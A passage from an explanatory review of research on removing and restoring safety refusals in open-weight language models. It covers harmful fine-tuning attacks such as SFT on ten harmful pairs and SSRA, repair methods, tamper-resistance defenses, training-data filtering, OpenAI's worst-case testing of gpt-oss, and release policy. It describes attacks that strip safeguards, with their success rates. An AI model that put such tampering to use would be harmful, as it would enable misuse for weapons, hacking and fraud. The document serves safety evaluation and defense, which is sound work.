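Several newer repairs build on this idea. In one, Yang, Tao and colleagues average a fine-tuned model's internal vectors over 256 harmful prompts and compare the result with the original model's average. They then find the weights that contribute most to the difference and restore their original values, a fraction of one percent of the weights at a time. Across 125 fine-tuned models, this cut the average share of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74%, while performance on the customers' tasks fell by about 2.9%. For models fine-tuned only on 100 harmful examples, it cut the average share of harmful answers on one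 test from 69% to 1.3%.

The 125 models include versions of the same Mistral that SSRD failed to repair, and their rates of harmful answers returned to the original level or below. But Yang and Tao used different test questions and a different judge. By their measure, the original Mistral gave harmful answers only 12% of the time, so there were many more refusals to restore than in the SSRD test.

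Yang, Tao and colleagues also tried a variant closer to SSRD. Instead of copying selected values back, it adjusts all the weights and penalizes large changes. This variant did worse. In one case the harmful rate stayed at 13%, and in another the score on the customer's task dropped from 65.5% to 48%. They concluded that adjusting every weight can make the model fit the repair prompts too closely. SSRD may not have this weakness, because it trains only LoRA's added parameters and gives each question its own target.

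In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start by making an unsafe copy of the original model. The difference between the two sets of weights contains what the model needs in order to refuse, but also changes that reduce its other abilities. They therefore keep only the part that matters most to the original model's processing of harmful questions, and add it to the customer's model. Training Llama 3.1 to sort news articles had left it refusing 4% of the harmful requests in one test. The repair raised this to 100% and lowered sorting accuracy by one point. Unlike SSRD, the method needs harmful answers to train the unsafe copy.

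The repair method most similar to SSRD is SafeReAct, by Li and colleagues. It also moves the representations of harmful prompts towards safer ones without using any answers. But it works on several layers instead of only the last, and a second loss term limits changes to the representations of ordinary prompts. SafeReAct also doesn't need a safe original model. It takes its targets from a copy of the unsafe model, after removing the parts most active in the model's special skill and adding a safety reminder to each prompt. This could help with a model like Mistral, whose original version is a poor source of targets.

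Four reasoning models gave harmful answers 23% to 45% of the time before SafeReAct and at most 1% of the time after it, and their GSM8K scores fell by no more than two points. Li's team also found that the repaired models refused at most 4% of harmless prompts. The models in these tests had become less safe through training for reasoning, medicine or finance, so the results do not show whether SafeReAct can undo a deliberate attack.

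## What do the results mean for releasing open-weight models?

An attacker who alters a model with public weights will not run SSRD on the altered copy, but a well-meaning user could. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own product has both the original and the fine-tuned version, so it could use SSRD to restore any refusals that the fine-tuning weakened.

The same problem affects every defense that acts during or after fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce such defenses. Any protection inside the model must therefore be in place before release.

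### Removing harmful knowledge from a finished model

Gong and colleagues tested three methods of "detoxifying" a model before release. DINM edits the model to replace harmful knowledge with safe content. WMDP and SOUL are unlearning methods, which train a model to forget selected material. The researchers then attacked each detoxified model with SFT on ten harmful pairs and, separately, with SSRA. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

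| Model (original rate) | Method | After detoxification | After SFT attack | After SSRA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2) | DINM | 0.0 | 90.7 | 27.3 |
| Llama (2) | WMDP | 4.0 | 94.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama (2) | SOUL | 4.0 | 84.7 | 12.7 |
| Beaver (40) | DINM | 24.0 | 78.7 | 36.7 |
| Beaver (40) | WMDP | 40.0 | 78.0 | 52.7 |
| Beaver (40) | SOUL | 32.0 | 82.7 | 52.0 |
| Mistral (64) | DINM | 8.0 | 82.0 | 12.0 |
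| Mistral (64) | WMDP | 68.0 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Mistral (64) | SOUL | 34.0 | 64.0 | 25.3 |

After SFT on ten pairs, the detoxified Llama models reached between 85% and 95%. The ordinary Llama had reached 90.7% with the same pairs, so detoxification made almost no difference, and the same was true of Beaver. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model the answers to 50 varied questions. The detoxified models must still have had most of the knowledge, and detoxification had mainly made them less likely to use it.

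WMDP did not lower the rate for any model even before the attacks. Its unlearning data cover specialized subjects such as dual-use biology, research that can be used for good or harm, but 41 of the 50 test questions concern illegal activity, physical harm, fraud or hate speech. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether WMDP removes the knowledge it targets.

SSRA reached 83.3% on the ordinary Llama but did much worse on versions detoxified with DINM or SOUL. Gong and colleagues conclude that both methods make models resistant to SSRA. The evidence for SOUL is weaker than the Llama figure suggests. On Llama, SSRA lowered the SOUL model's utility by about 17 points, so the attack failed partly because it damaged the model. On Beaver, SSRA did about as well after SOUL as after WMDP. An attacker who fails with SSRA can also switch to SFT.

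Gong and colleagues note one exception to the failure against SFT. SOUL had cut Mistral's rate from 64% to 34%. SFT then raised it back to 64%, which undid all of SOUL's reduction but was still below the 88.7% that the ordinary Mistral reached after SFT on the same ten pairs.

They offer no separate explanation for Mistral. They argue that, in general, a well-aligned model rarely produces harmful text, so unlearning has little to remove. They add that unlearning datasets lack variety and that it is hard to define exactly what a model should forget. Mistral originally answered most harmful questions, so the first point might explain why SOUL had more effect on it than on Llama. But that can't be the whole explanation, because DINM lowered Mistral's rate much further, to 8%, and SFT then raised it to 82%.

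The three models in the second round gave the same result. After DINM, SFT reached 96% on Llama-2-13B, 88% on Llama-3-8B and about 86% on Qwen-2-7B, slightly more than it had without detoxification.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training. If a(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated attack a on the parameters θ, training adjusts θ to minimize

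L(θ) = E_a [ L_ref(a(θ)) ],

where E_a is the average over the simulated attacks, and L_ref is low when the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. A second term protects the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa's team reported that TAR was the first method to withstand their tests, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was "tractable".

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general abilities. They train the model to respond to harmful questions with good answers to unrelated ones, such as how to make coffee. Harmful fine-tuning then makes those good answers less likely, which should leave the attacker with a model that no longer refuses but can't answer anything well.

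Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers of defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once. But when outside teams attack the same kinds of defense, even the best last only several hundred steps.

Hossain's team built TamperBench to test models and defenses uniformly. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

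On every model, at least one attack raised the average harmfulness score above 0.74. The highest scores for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Like SSRA's highest rates, these scores come from the best of many attempts. A few tests on larger models gave similar results, with scores of up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 to which other teams had added defenses. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model.

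The team itself also applied seven defenses, including TAR and SDD, to three models. On two of the models, SDD and three other defenses changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack. A tuned version of the Booster defense cut that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every tuned defense.

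Kuo and colleagues found that even simpler attacks defeat leading safeguards of this kind, and concluded that a robust defense would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

### Leaving harmful material out of the training data

One way to do that is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts related to biological threats removed. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing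 power used for training.

O'Brien's team tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models this knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other defenses.

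These experiments measured knowledge, while Gong and colleagues measured willingness to answer, so their figures are not comparable. The filtered models had not been trained as chatbots and had no refusals to remove. Filtering seems best suited to specialized subjects. Much of what a model needs to write a fraudulent email or a hateful post is ordinary language and common knowledge, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the model.

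Even for biology, filtering has a clear limit, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine, though the researchers point out that the model may add little, since the attacker could use the search engine directly. Adding circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes harmful text, stopped the models from using the passages. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

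Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it filtered the training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. After the team trained both models not to refuse, the models did about equally well on biology tests. A model can probably learn a subject nearly as well from half of the texts about it, so a filter has to catch almost all of them.

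### Testing a model without its refusals

Wallace's team at OpenAI also tested what a capable attacker could make gpt-oss do. Developers of open models had often reported how reliably the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation seriously flawed, because an attacker will modify the model before using it.

They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

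On one test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored higher than human experts. A developer who had tested only the released model could not have learned from that score what the model knew. The altered model remained weak on other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it did far worse than experts.

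Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. It was slightly better at biology than the best open-weight models of the time, but the researchers gave those models no comparable training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

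According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had an interest in finding that the model was below that level, but the test was demanding, since few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's.

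### Should developers judge a model as if it had no refusals?

Gong and colleagues give no advice on whether to release model weights. They conclude that safety alignment is fragile and that current defenses are inadequate, and they hope their work will help others build stronger ones. But their results support the argument that developers should judge an open-weight model as if it had no refusals, because attackers can remove refusals easily, the dangerous knowledge remains afterwards, and a developer cannot take back a released model. OpenAI comes close to this position in the model card, where it says that a rigorous assessment should include the ways malicious people could feasibly modify the model.

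There is strong evidence that removing refusals takes few resources for models of up to eight billion parameters, and the few tests on larger models gave similar results. Even people who don't know how to fine-tune a model can misuse it, because once one person has removed its refusals and published the altered copy, anyone can download it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

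SSRA provides good evidence that knowledge remains in the model, since its training data contain no answers. It is less certain how much of a model's ability survives the removal of refusals. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two ways of removing refusals from six models. One left the models' abilities mostly intact, while the other made them invent facts far more often and follow instructions less well. A high attack success rate can therefore exaggerate the danger. Halloran also found that ordinary fine-tuning made the more capable altered models worse at attacking other language models, but an attacker has no reason to use it.

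Filtering training data is a different answer to the claim that knowledge remains, because a model cannot output information it never learned. Both this point and Halloran's results are reasons to measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, as OpenAI did, rather than reasons to trust refusals.

It is hard to dispute that a release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model once people can download it. The developer can still delete the official copy, and companies that host open models can filter requests and answers, but neither measure affects a private copy. Other safeguards lie outside the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers or the police may intervene. These obstacles can justify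 accepting some risk from a release. But they would be just as effective if the model had never refused any request, so they are no reason to count its refusals as protection against a determined attacker.

Most users never change a model's parameters, so refusals still protect them when the released version would otherwise give dangerous advice or help with an impulsive request. Developers therefore have good reason to test the model both with and without its refusals.

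Another objection is that a model without refusals may be no more dangerous than what is already available. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it released gpt-oss. It is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release adds little risk by this standard, while the total risk keeps growing. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level.

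It has also become harder to argue that open models are too weak to matter. Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. On the company's own set of real-world tasks, Ergo succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 85% for Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5. Two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, succeeded 55% and 41% of the time. On a public set of scientific tasks, however, Ergo scored 21% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%. These tests don't measure help with weapons or crime, but a more capable model is generally more useful to an attacker. A single developer's decision to withhold its weights would also have a limited effect. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

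Open weights also bring benefits that tests of dangerous abilities don't measure. Kuo and colleagues mention privacy, since users can run a model on their own machines without sending data to anyone. Amazon reports that customers want to adapt models with their own data and keep control of them. O'Brien and colleagues add transparency and a wider distribution of power over AI. Open weights made the research on SSRA and SSRD possible, because both methods need access to a model's internal vectors. Developers can estimate the risk more realistically by judging a model as if it had no refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it, but they must still weigh that risk against these benefits.
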